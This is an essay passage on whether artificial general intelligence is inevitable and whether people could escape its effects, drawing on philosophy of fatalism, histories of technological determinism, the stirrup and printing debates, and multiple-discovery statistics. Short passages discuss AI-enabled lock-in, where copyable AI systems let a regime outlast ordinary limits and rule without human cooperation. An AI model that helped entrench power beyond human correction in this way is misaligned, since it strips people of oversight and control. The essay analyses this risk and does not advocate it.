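# Could artificial general intelligence become humanity's fate? Technological determinism, fatalism and permanent loss of control

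## What does it mean to call a technology a fate?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Many of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, and people often talk about it as a coming event, like an eclipse. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". Garrison Lovely quotes this line to dispute it in his Guardian column *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further than Altman. He predicted that human and machine intelligence would fuse in the mid-2040s, and he called this fusion, the Singularity, our "destiny", as Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). The fear that goes with such talk is far older than computers, and Zimmerman (2026) finds it in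 the stories of Icarus and the Golem of Prague.

Talk of fate mixes the question of whether AGI will arrive whatever people do with the question of whether people could escape what it brings once it is here. The answers can differ. AGI might be bound to arrive but have consequences that people could escape. Or its arrival might depend on a few decisions that people could easily make differently, and still lead to a situation nobody can undo.

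### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences matter for any claim that it is inevitable. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as roughly matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written at the research organisation RAND, uses a stricter definition, which requires AGI to do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

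Sarma and colleagues also show how much the wording of a question can change the answer. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both forecasts look dated now, but the 69-year gap is still instructive. Automating all labour requires not only capable machines but also millions of employers, regulators and customers who decide to use them. The more human decisions a definition of AGI includes, the harder it is to show that AGI will come whatever people decide.

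Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues have in mind a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. They add that even this system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the mathematics of computation limit any intelligence. So the existence of a superintelligence wouldn't by itself settle whether escape is possible.

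Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. It doesn't settle whether humanity could escape such a fate either, because a perfectly aligned system controlled by a tyrant would pursue the tyrant's goals.

### Four ideas that people run together

A patient with a serious infection is deciding whether to see a doctor. Greek philosophers used a similar example to argue that effort is pointless if the future is fixed. "It was bound to happen" could express any of four different ideas about her situation.

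Determinism is the view that every event follows from earlier causes, human choices included. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines it more precisely as the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything afterwards. If that is right, the patient's upbringing, her fever and her sister's nagging cause her to go to the doctor, who prescribes the antibiotic that cures her. Her decision to go has causes, but it is also one of the causes of her recovery. Philosophers disagree about whether determinism is true. We don't need to settle that to ask whether AGI will arrive, because determinism is compatible with both a future in which people build AGI and one in which they decide against it.

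Fatalism is the view that an outcome will come about whatever anyone chooses. On this view, whether a patient recovers or dies does not depend on whether she sees a doctor. The philosopher Earl Conee, in *Fatalism*, describes fated things as "out of anyone's control, bound to be". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, the word often means an attitude of resignation in everyday speech, while philosophers mostly use it for the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do.

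Fatalism in the "whatever anyone chooses" sense is very hard to hold as a view about everything. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, calls the idea that choices have no influence on future events "barely coherent". Whether the doctor's phone rings, for example, depends on whether the patient calls. But fatalism about a single outcome is coherent and sometimes true. A common cold clears up, and some cancers kill, whether or not the patient sees a doctor.

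Determinism and fatalism can each be true without the other. We can treat the outcome as a function of the patient's choice. Determinism is then the claim that something earlier fixed which choice the patient would make, while fatalism is the claim that the function gives the same output whatever the patient chooses.

The phrase "whatever anyone chooses" is also ambiguous about who is choosing. An epidemic may reach a town whatever one resident does, but miss it if all the residents stay at home. Similarly, AGI could be inevitable even if one engineer resigns in protest, but avoidable if every major government and company agreed to stop. Much of the disagreement about AGI is about how many people would have to act together and how likely they are to do it.

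An outcome can be predictable without being fated. The patient's sister may know that the patient will go to the doctor, because she always does, but the patient still chooses to go. The same holds for the trends behind AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. They multiply annual growth factors of about 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The trend has been steady enough to extrapolate, but the growth in investment still depends on people deciding to spend money.

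Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that this development shapes society. On this view, antibiotics in the example arrived once chemistry was advanced enough to produce them, and they then changed hospitals, families and working lives. Because the view is about whole societies, it allows that the patient can still decide to stay at home, and die of her infection.

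A person can believe that one particular invention was inevitable without believing that all technology follows a fixed course. For example, they might think that if the chemist who found a certain antibiotic had never been born, somebody else would have found it. The claim that AGI will arrive whatever people do is similarly narrow, and it needs its own support.

Calling AGI a fate is also a stronger claim than calling it likely. Fisher and Severini make this distinction when they separate "strong" from "weak" believers in a world transformed by AI. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge counts as a strong believer, since in 1983 he asserted that a technological singularity was inevitable, though he granted that nobody could yet predict how it would come about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak believer because he made a comparable transformation depend on two conditions he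 thought likely but not guaranteed, that current trends continue and that superintelligence is technically feasible.

People who blur these distinctions can mistake a warning for a claim about fate. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds deterministic thinking among AI pessimists, optimists and critics alike. Its example of a pessimist is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that human extinction or disempowerment is virtually certain without immediate, radical action to halt or slow the development of superintelligence. But a doctor who tells a patient that she will die without antibiotics isn't a fatalist. The prognosis depends on what the patient does, which is why the doctor tells her. MIRI may be wrong about the danger, but its warning is close to the opposite of fatalism. The determinist label better fits the paper's optimist, the investor Marc Andreessen,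 who on the paper's reading assumes that more technology and freer markets reliably produce more human flourishing.

### The two claims inside technological determinism

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes the strong form of technological determinism as the view that technological development "follows its own internal logic and dictates social change". This view combines two claims, that technology develops along a set course and that it sets the course of society. Either claim could be true while the other is false.

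In *Introductory essay*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) see a partial truth in the claim about society, because technology does affect how people live together, though always alongside politics, economics and culture. They reject the claim about technology and think it does harm, because people who believe that technology "just changes" will ask how to adapt to it rather than how to shape it.

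The discovery of a technology could be inevitable even if its effects on people were not. Suppose chemists were bound to discover antibiotics in the twentieth century. Countries could still have built very different health systems around the same drugs, and a patient's chances of recovery would have depended a lot on which country she lived in.

Cars show how the claim about society could be true on its own. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gives this example in the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*. Once Americans had built spread-out cities around the car, it was hard to create dense centres for pedestrians. On this account, people chose the car, which then constrained them. Dafoe is wary of relying on such cases because he suspects that the path people took was often the most viable one anyway, so different early choices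 would have led to much the same place.

In his own view, technology only creates options, but military and economic competition pushes societies to take them. The broad pattern may be inevitable, while people keep some say over who develops a technology, how, and what they use it for first. Whether a development is inevitable therefore depends on how specifically we describe it. "Somebody builds AGI eventually" could be close to inevitable even if "this company builds it by this method, with these safeguards" is far from settled.

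Accounts of AGI as destiny tend to leave out details. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines an essay in which Altman describes how humanity learned to melt sand, turn it into computer chips and end up with AI. This summary makes the sequence look inevitable and omits the people who chose to fund one project and drop another.

### When is a destiny unassailable?

The question of escape calls for a different set of distinctions. Suppose AGI arrives and people hate the result. The result is an unassailable destiny if it passes three tests:

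- Nobody can leave it.
- Every attempt to change it fails.
- It does not end by itself.

A dictatorship with sealed borders and an efficient secret police can keep everyone in and crush every revolt for decades. But a fate must also not end by itself, and dictatorships tend to, because dictators die and their heirs quarrel.

A road network is nearly the reverse. Anyone with the money can move from a city built for cars to one built for walking, and a determined council can rip up a road at great expense. But the network doesn't disappear on its own, because people who need the roads to get to work keep paying for repairs.

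Extinction passes all three tests, though in an odd way, because nobody is left to try to change it. It also shows that the tests apply to a state of affairs once it exists and don't show how likely it was beforehand. If the patient dies, her death is unassailable, but it doesn't follow that she was fated to die of this infection, since antibiotics might have saved her.

Two of the tests are harder to apply than they look. Whether anyone can leave depends on how far the system extends. Exiles from a closed country can send back money, weapons and radio broadcasts, but a worldwide system would leave them nowhere to go. A record of failed attempts can't show that every attempt must fail, since a regime that has put down nine revolts may lose to the tenth. Showing that requires a reason why attempts are hopeless, for instance that the rulers no longer depend on anyone who could refuse an order.

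AI bears most directly on the test of ending by itself. Genewein and colleagues point out that operators can copy an AI system and its memories, back it up and move it to new hardware, so it can outlast any one machine. A government that ran on such systems would lack one of the ordinary reasons governments end. It could still end for other reasons, so this falls well short of showing lock-in, a state in which no one can change some feature of the world, such as who rules.

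### Why the two questions need different evidence

One could find out whether the patient will go to the doctor by asking about her habits, her fears and the distance to the clinic, but finding out whether she could still go if she fell into a coma would require studying the coma.

The question of whether artificial general intelligence will arrive is like the first inquiry, because it concerns causes that act on people who can still choose, such as investors, engineers, generals and voters. There is plenty of evidence about how earlier inventions came about, what competition did to those who held back, and whether any society has turned down a technology that promised power. Much of this evidence can be read in more than one way.

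Forecasts about AGI can also change the behaviour of the people who hear them. Fisher and Severini observe that the belief that AGI will transform society creates pressure to get there first. MacKenzie and Wajcman worry instead about passivity, which would have a similar effect, because people who think a technology is coming anyway have less reason to resist it. Confidence that AGI is inevitable can therefore help bring it about, so steady progress towards AGI is weaker evidence of fate than it appears.

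The question of escape is like the inquiry into the coma. It concerns power over people who no longer have a choice that counts. The answer depends on who or what controls weapons, production and communication, whether that controller needs human cooperation, and how long it could last. History helps less here because every regime so far has relied on people, who can disobey, change sides and grow old. The answer has to draw more on studies of present AI systems and on arguments about what later ones could do, and those arguments are less reliable than a historical record. Evidence on one question is also hard to apply to the other. The fall of past dictatorships has little bearing on whether companies will build AGI, and a race between companies, even one that nobody could stop, is no evidence that the winner's system could keep power for a century.

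## Does technology decide what kind of society people live in?

Karl Marx gave a famous short version of the claim that technology sets the course of society. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), he wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". Taken literally, this means that a historian could work out who ruled a society by knowing only how its people ground their grain.

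Marx wrote the book to attack the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, who had tried to derive the workshop, the machine and the wage worker from the general idea of the division of labour. Marx replied that people divide work differently depending on the tools they have. A steam-mill needs a different arrangement of workers from a hand-mill, so no single principle could explain both.

Marx's own history in the same book fits the slogan badly. He dates machinery proper to the end of the eighteenth century, and on his account much of industrial society already existed by then. Precious metals from America had raised profits while wages and rents lost value. Feudal lords had dismissed their retinues, and landowners had turned fields into pasture, which left many people without a livelihood. Merchants gathered such people into workshops long before steam engines drove the work. Marx also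 has causes running in both directions, since each big invention leads to a finer division of labour, which prompts new inventions. In *Machinery and Modern Industry*, a chapter of *Capital*, he says that change began with the workers in the early workshops but with the instruments of labour in modern industry.

So the line about the mills is a poor guide to Marx's view, but many readers took it as a summary. In 1921 the economist Alvin Hansen called Marxism a technological interpretation of history. In 1984 the sociologist Donald MacKenzie recalled that many people had still accepted Hansen's view not long before.

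### From cultural lag to the needs of machines

The American economist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929) extended the claim from who rules to how people think. He wrote that "the machine throws out anthropomorphic habits of thought". Someone who tends a loom learns that it stops because a belt has slipped, not because a spirit is angry. Veblen expected this way of thinking to spread to religion and law. The idea is hard to test because the people who worked with machines also moved to cities, went to school and read newspapers.

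In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the time between a change in material conditions and the change in laws and customs that adapts to it. Factory machinery, for example, injured American workers for decades before states passed laws to compensate them. Lag explains why society rarely changes as soon as a new machine arrives. It also makes technological determinism harder to refute, since a defender can always answer that a missing effect will come later. The compensation laws also varied between states, though the machines were much the same. Some states ran their own insurance funds, while others left the business to private insurers.

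In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner asked more precisely how a machine could shape a social order. He also argued that inventions come in a roughly fixed sequence, but his two-part account of how they affect society doesn't depend on that claim.

One is the kind of workforce a technology requires. Heilbroner uses the hand-mill to stand for late medieval technology in general, which needed craftsmen with some skill, who could work at home or in a small shop at irregular hours. Nineteenth-century steam technology needed less-skilled workers, and it needed them all at the factory whenever the engine was running, because one engine could drive a hundred looms.

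A change of machines changes who supervises the work as well as who does it. A master can see everything two apprentices do, but a factory with hundreds of workers needs managers, and a more intricate production process needs more elaborate controls to keep it going.

Heilbroner is cautious about extending this claim beyond the workplace. The Soviet Union called itself socialist although its machinery resembled that of the older capitalism, so he suggests that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written of "the industrial manager" rather than the industrial capitalist. He also repeats a warning from the writer S. C. Gilfillan against crediting the typewriter with bringing women into offices, because Japan had women office workers but hardly used typewriters.

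Society also affects which machines people build and use. Engineers have to design machines to suit the education and wages of the available workers, and an employer with plenty of cheap labour has little reason to buy labour-saving equipment. The system of interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but it did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions. Understanding Society's *Technological inevitability* (2008) adds that the ancient world had the water mill but never fully developed it, which fits poorly with Marx's slogan.

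With these qualifications, Heilbroner calls his position "soft determinism", a phrase he takes from the philosopher William James. He means that technology strongly shapes how a society organises production, but other causes matter too. He also limits the claim to a period of history in which firms in a market economy adopt new machines one by one, nobody decides for society as a whole, and governments have developed few ways to steer the process. He thinks technology will keep acting on people like an outside force until the public has far more control over it.

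The 1994 volume *Does Technology Drive History?* reprinted this essay with a new chapter in which Heilbroner reconsidered it. In his review of the volume, Brian Martin describes the new chapter as a retreat towards soft determinism, in which technology and society act on each other. The change was smaller than that suggests, because Heilbroner had already used the term "soft determinism" in 1967 and had written that the steam-mill produced the rising inventor-manufacturer, who also "gave us the steam-mill".

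### What counts as technological determinism

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, writing in the same volume, found that people used the term for three different ideas:

- **Normative:** people come to judge by efficiency and productivity alone, independently of political and ethical values. The French thinker Jacques Ellul held a view of this kind.
- **Unintended consequences:** technology has effects that nobody can foresee.
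- **Nomological, or law-like:** a given technology causes a given form of social life, much as heat causes water to boil.

Bimber argues that only the law-like idea is both about technology and deterministic. The normative idea treats people's values as the cause. Technology often has unforeseen effects, but so do laws and wars, and an effect that nobody foresaw may still have been avoidable.

Even the law-like idea counts as technological determinism only if "technology" means the machines themselves. If the word also covers the way people organise production, the theory partly explains society by society. Reading Marx as a technological determinist runs into this problem. The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?* recounts that Bimber used the dispute over Marx as his test case and concluded that a theory of history that met the law-like standard would be implausible. Marx's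 account of the workshop certainly doesn't meet it, because he gives such a large role to merchants, markets and landless labourers.

### The stirrup and the knight

A law-like theory needs cases in which the technology comes first and the new society follows from it. In 1962 the American historian Lynn White Jr. offered one in his book *Medieval Technology and Social Change*. He argued that the stirrup produced feudalism, the system in which a vassal held land from a lord in return for military service and an oath of loyalty. The argument, which Hemming, in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, sets out in detail, runs as follows:

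1. In the 730s Charles Martel, the ruler of the Franks, recognised the military value of the stirrup, which had recently reached western Europe.
2. Stirrups braced a rider so well that he could hold a lance under his arm and strike with the weight of the charging horse.
3. This made cavalry much more effective, and the Franks moved from fighting mainly on foot to fighting mainly on horseback.
4. Warhorses were expensive, so Martel gave his warriors land on which to raise and keep them.
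5. These grants in return for service became feudalism, which Martel's successors spread across much of Europe.

White took much of this causal chain from the German legal historian Heinrich Brunner, who had argued in the nineteenth century that Martel reorganised his realm to pay for cavalry because of Muslim invaders from Spain. *The Stirrup Controversy* (Sloan, 1994) explains that White kept the structure of Brunner's argument but rejected the invasion as the cause. White then needed another cause for the social revolution, and he proposed the stirrup.

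Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton replied in 1963 with a review called "Technical Determinism". Hilton addressed White's separate argument about the plough, and Sawyer addressed the stirrup. Sawyer's main objection was that the stirrup made new methods of fighting possible but not inevitable, so its arrival could not by itself explain why the Franks adopted them. White had half conceded this by writing that a new technology "merely opens a door", but Walton (2022), in *Stirrup Thesis*, points out that elsewhere in the book White described things as happening "inevitably".

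Sawyer's objection would hold even if White had all his facts right, but in 1970 D. A. Bullough and Bernard Bachrach showed that he had some of them wrong, and later work has weakened nearly every step of his argument. According to Arab sources, the Franks fought on foot when Martel defeated the invaders at the Battle of Tours in 732. Walton adds that the Franks didn't widely adopt stirrups until well after that battle, and that charging with the lance didn't become a common and decisive tactic until the twelfth century, some four hundred years later than White claimed. The Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups and still fought the Normans on foot at Hastings in 1066.

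Researchers have tested the mechanical step in this argument. Peter Connolly reconstructed Roman cavalry saddles from archaeological finds, and the historian and horsewoman Ann Hyland tried one on her horse. They found that its four horns held a rider firmly enough to thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured the force a rider could deliver. Stirrups added less than 30%, while the improved saddles and lance rests of the fifteenth century doubled the energy of the blow. If striking power could reorganise a society, the saddle should have caused a larger upheaval than the stirrup.

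Sloan's comparison with other armies is the strongest evidence against the law-like claim. Heavily armoured cavalry fought effectively without stirrups long before 700, so stirrups were not necessary for heavy cavalry. After 700, armoured horsemen outside France used stirrups in societies that did not become feudal, which shows that stirrups were not sufficient to produce feudalism.

The causation may even have run the other way, from politics to ways of fighting. The historian Stephen Morillo argues that cavalry rose because weak governments could not recruit and drill good infantry, which left the fighting to landed men who had trained as warriors since childhood. In another chapter of the 1994 volume, Peter Perdue compared agriculture in China, medieval western Europe and eighteenth-century Russia. Martin reports that Perdue found no single factor, whether technology, population or class,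 that could explain the changes.

Some of White's thesis survives. Walton accepts that stirrups and better saddles slowly contributed to mounted shock combat, and thinks they may have influenced the knight's social role more than they influenced battles. Hemming separates the claim that riders needed stirrups to stay in the saddle, which experiments have refuted, from the wider question of how military techniques and social structures affect each other, which remains open. Hemming also quotes a 2021 undergraduate textbook that still repeats the simple version of the thesis, in which the arrival of the stirrup led to vassals and full-time knights.

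### What did printing change?

Printing is a better case for determinism because researchers can compare hundreds of cities instead of relying on one sequence of events. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 about 200 of more than 1,000 historic European cities had one, according to VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change*. Dittmar found in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) that cities with presses in the 1400s grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities.

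Printers may have moved to cities that were about to boom anyway. Dittmar checked whether the printing cities had any advantage before the press arrived and found none. He also used distance from Mainz as what economists call an instrument, something that affects growth only by affecting which cities get the press. Cities close to Mainz tended to get presses early because the craft spread from there, not because they had better prospects. If those cities also grew faster, printing is the likely reason. The method fails if being near Mainz helped a city in some other way, such as through trade along the Rhine.

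The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Rough Type's *Cities of the page*, estimated the advantage at 20 to 78 percentage points of growth. By those estimates, printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of all European city growth in the century.

Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014) applied the same instrument to religion. Cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. An earlier version of the paper put the effect at 52 points for 1530 and found that it weakened as the century went on.

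A difference of 29 points is large and good evidence that a technology can push a society in a particular direction. But it is only a difference in odds, and Venice and Paris, which were among the great printing centres of Europe, stayed Catholic. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that print was crucial in Germany during Luther's early years as a public figure, but doubt that the German pattern holds elsewhere.

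The Reformation also changed printing. The early presses produced more copies than they could sell, as *Print and the Reformation* (2017) describes. *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) found that religious printing in the vernacular rose sharply immediately after 1517, when Luther began his protest. It rose in Catholic cities as well as Protestant ones, and non-religious books followed a similar pattern. Part of the effect we attribute to the press therefore came from people who had decided to write for a public that couldn't read Latin.

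Both city studies compare places inside Europe, so they can't show what printing does in a society with different institutions. China and Korea offer some evidence. According to Boston University's *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024), Chinese printers had movable characters by around 1000 CE, four centuries before Gutenberg. But they mostly kept to carved wooden blocks, which suited a script with thousands of characters. Printed classics helped candidates study for the civil service examinations, so printing probably supported the imperial bureaucracy more than it undermined it. Korean printers were casting metal type by the thirteenth century, and the oldest surviving book printed with it dates from 1377. The Korean court later ran its own type foundries and printed small editions, largely for officials and scholars.

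Jewish refugees from Spain opened a Hebrew press in Istanbul, the Ottoman capital, in the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek printers followed. Yet nobody ran a lasting press for books in Ottoman Turkish until Ibrahim Müteferrika opened his in the 1720s, and he published fewer than two dozen titles. Historians disagree about whether the main obstacle was official hostility, the interests of scribes, the difficulty of casting Arabic script or a shortage of buyers. In the 1994 volume, Richard Bulliet examined an earlier case, block printing in medieval Islamic countries, and concluded that social barriers had kept it out of mainstream culture.

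These comparisons don't all count equally against the determinist. China and Korea had a different technique from Gutenberg's, with different costs, and a determinist can fairly say that different machines produced different results. The Ottoman case avoids this reply, because European-style presses were working in the capital itself. But it mainly shows that a society can leave a technology largely unused for more than two centuries. It doesn't show what mass printing in Turkish would have done to the empire in 1550. A determinist about the effects of technology can accept the delay and say that the effects come only with adoption. (Whether a society can afford to hold back while its rivals adopt is a different matter.)

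### A narrower range of societies

The determinist's best reply is that technology rules out some kinds of society but doesn't determine which of the others people live in. Heilbroner came close to this view in 1967. He couldn't say whether a society built on computers would be run by capitalists or commissars, but he was sure it would have "the technician and the bureaucrat".

This claim fits the cases that contradict the law-like one. East and West Germany began in 1945 with broadly similar industry and engineering traditions, but had opposite systems of property and government for four decades. Both still had factories with managers, shifts and technical schools. In the Mondragon cooperatives of Spain's Basque Country, the workers own the firms, but the firms still have managers, appointed by councils that the workers elect.

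If determinists can redraw the range of workable societies whenever a new kind of society appears, no evidence could count against their theory. To make it testable, they have to name in advance the features that a technology requires. If the strong claim is right, societies with the same technology will end up with the same social order wherever they start, and that order will change after the machines arrive, not before. If the narrower claim is right, societies will converge only on the named features and may still differ in everything else. A single society that ran the technology successfully for a long time without one of those features would refute the narrower claim.

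Societies that use the same technology may grow alike, but that alone wouldn't prove that the technology made them alike, because people copy one another. Soviet planners hired American engineers and built factories to American designs, so Soviet industry resembled American industry partly through imitation. Better evidence would come from people who tried to do without a feature that the technology supposedly requires, and failed for reasons we could trace to the machines. Workers' committees took over many Russian factories after the revolution of 1917, and within a few years the Soviet government had put individual managers back in charge. The machines may have required such managers, but civil war, hunger and the government's wish for control could explain their return just as well.

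If the narrower claim is right, AGI might widen the range of workable societies. In Heilbroner's account, technology shapes society through the workforce it requires, and in 1967 he already thought automation might drastically reduce the need for labour time. Industrial rulers needed many trained workers to turn up and cooperate, which limited what those rulers could do. AGI would relax that limit. People could share the output and work less, or a small group could govern without needing much from anybody else.

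Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar assumption in a 2025 video lecture about AI and jobs. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) treats the lecture as determinist, because Sanders speaks of AI as a force that acts on society from outside. But he also proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund health care for all. Those proposals make sense only if very different kinds of society could use the same technology.

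## Do inventions arrive in a fixed order?

Technological determinism also includes the claim that inventions follow a set course. The main evidence is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same invention or finding. In 1922 William Ogburn, the sociologist of cultural lag, and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases. They argued, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. Once boats and steam engines existed, they reasoned, somebody was bound to put an engine in a boat.

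The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. He had examined 264 discoveries that more than one person had made independently, usually two people but in two cases nine, and he proposed that every discovery is in principle a "multiple" of this kind. When only one person makes a discovery, it is often because they published it and everyone else stopped looking. The physicist Henry Cavendish provides a natural test of this idea, because he left much of his work unpublished when he died in 1810. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that other scientists later made many of the same discoveries without knowing about his.

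Robert Heilbroner added two observations in his 1967 essay. Technology rarely leaps ahead, so nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. And informed people can often predict the next steps. (Successful predictions are weaker evidence, since companies spend money on what they expect to come.) Heilbroner thought that inventors need both the right knowledge and an industry able to make the parts. The transistor shows why the parts matter. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, two decades before Bell Labs built one, but the materials of his day would almost certainly have made a working version impossible, according to Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*

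The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, defend an especially strong version of the argument in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley. They expect much the same inventions to appear, in much the same order and by much the same methods, whatever people choose now.

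Barnett and colleagues give several examples of people inventing the same thing at nearly the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones at the same patent office. Bell's filing was the fifth that day and Gray's was the thirty-ninth. Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids around central plazas,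 currency, monarchs, tax officials and professional armies.

This question combines three claims. The evidence is strong that prerequisites limit the order in which inventions can appear. For example, nobody can make a telescope before somebody can grind a lens. The evidence is weaker that inventions appear soon after they become possible, and weakest that different inventors will arrive at much the same design.

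### Discoveries that nobody makes

A list of multiple discoveries can't include discoveries that nobody made, and if there are many of those, discovery is less inevitable than the list suggests. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton estimated how many there are with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a chance event happens when it has many opportunities but is unlikely at each one. The historian Derek de Solla Price had earlier pictured a thousand blindfolded men who each reach up at random for one of a thousand apples. Some apples are grabbed by one man, some by several, and some by none.

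Suppose people make each possible discovery m times on average. The probability that exactly k people make a particular discovery is then mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!, where e is about 2.718. If m is 1, the chance that nobody makes it is e⁻¹, or 37%. The chance that exactly one person makes it is also 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more.

Discoveries would be nearly inevitable only if the average were much higher. For people to miss only 1% of possible discoveries, e⁻ᵐ has to equal 0.01, which gives an average of 4.6 discoverers per possible discovery. About 95% of the discoveries that people did make would then be multiples.

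| Average number of discoverers | Nobody | One person | Two or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 36% | 19% | 35% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 1.4 | 25% | 35% | 41% | 54% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 5% | 94% | 95% |

Simonton could estimate the average, m, from the multiples alone. In the Poisson model, discoveries made by three people are m/3 times as common as discoveries made by two, so he could calculate m from that ratio. His estimates ranged from about 0.8 to 1.4, depending on the list he used. With averages in that range, between a quarter and nearly half of all possible discoveries would not be made.

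Potter's more recent count used a different method and gave a similar result. He took about 190 major inventions of 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for rivals to each inventor. He found another serious attempt or a workable description for 105 of them (55%), and in 72 of those cases (38% of the total) more than one inventor succeeded or came close. These shares correspond to Poisson averages of about 1.4 and 0.9. Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant new technologies were invented by two or more teams at about the same time. Potter's count supports a much weaker claim, since he found no rival for 85 of the inventions he studied. Some of his classifications were judgement calls, and he could not always tell whether rivals had worked independently.

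The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) cites Simonton in support of inevitability, because the statistics make inventors look interchangeable. They may well be, but that doesn't make discoveries inevitable, because interchangeable inventors can still leave some discoveries unmade.

A better objection is that Simonton's method probably overestimates the number of missed discoveries. Scientists who learn that a rival has published usually drop the problem, so the lists leave out many second discoveries that were already under way. A discovery that everyone misses can also be made later. The model therefore bears more on when an invention arrives than on whether it ever does.

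### Which discoveries have a backup?

In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found that some discoveries are more likely than others to attract people, contrary to another assumption of the simple Poisson model. They studied 12,564 highly cited papers from 1900 to 2020, each of which tended to displace an older paper it cited, and counted as multiples any that displaced the same older paper. A few older papers had far more successors than a Poisson distribution predicts, and Merton's and Simonton's lists had the same long tail.

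A mixture of popular and neglected problems would produce this pattern. If half of all possible discoveries averaged 4.6 discoverers and the other half averaged 0.2, the overall average would be 2.4. A single Poisson curve with that average would leave 9% of discoveries unmade, but the mixture would leave 41% unmade, because people would miss 1% of the popular discoveries and 82% of the neglected ones.

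Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable. One good example they give is that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently reached the same result about the limits of computation in 1936. They also treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's work on DNA as an independent route to the double helix, which is doubtful because James Watson and Francis Crick used Franklin's X-ray results when they built their model. Like Merton's data, theirs include only discoveries that somebody made.

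Studies that start from a whole field rather than from famous cases find much lower rates of multiple discovery. The economist Matt Clancy reviews several in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project would be about 2.5%. In structural biology, 2.9% of proteins were discovered independently by more than one team between 1999 and 2017.

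Clancy uses such figures to ask what happens when a researcher abandons an idea. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54–67%. For an important idea with a 10% annual chance, it is 12%. The 10% is illustrative, but researchers do compete more over promising problems. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the main lines of knowledge would develop much the same whichever ideas individual researchers abandoned, but the details could differ. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only later are less likely to be found by someone else, because few people are looking for them.

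Merton recognised limits of this kind himself in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists it takes to make a given discovery likely. If funders supported only one or two of those scientists, he warned, the discovery could become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

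Multiple discovery is therefore good evidence that an invention would survive the loss of one inventor. If Hall had become a lawyer, Héroult would still have found the process. But both men relied on the same chemistry and on newly cheap electricity from dynamos, so their simultaneous discovery doesn't show what would have happened without those conditions. Similarly, the fact that several companies are trying to build AGI shows only that no single one is indispensable.

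### What prerequisites leave open

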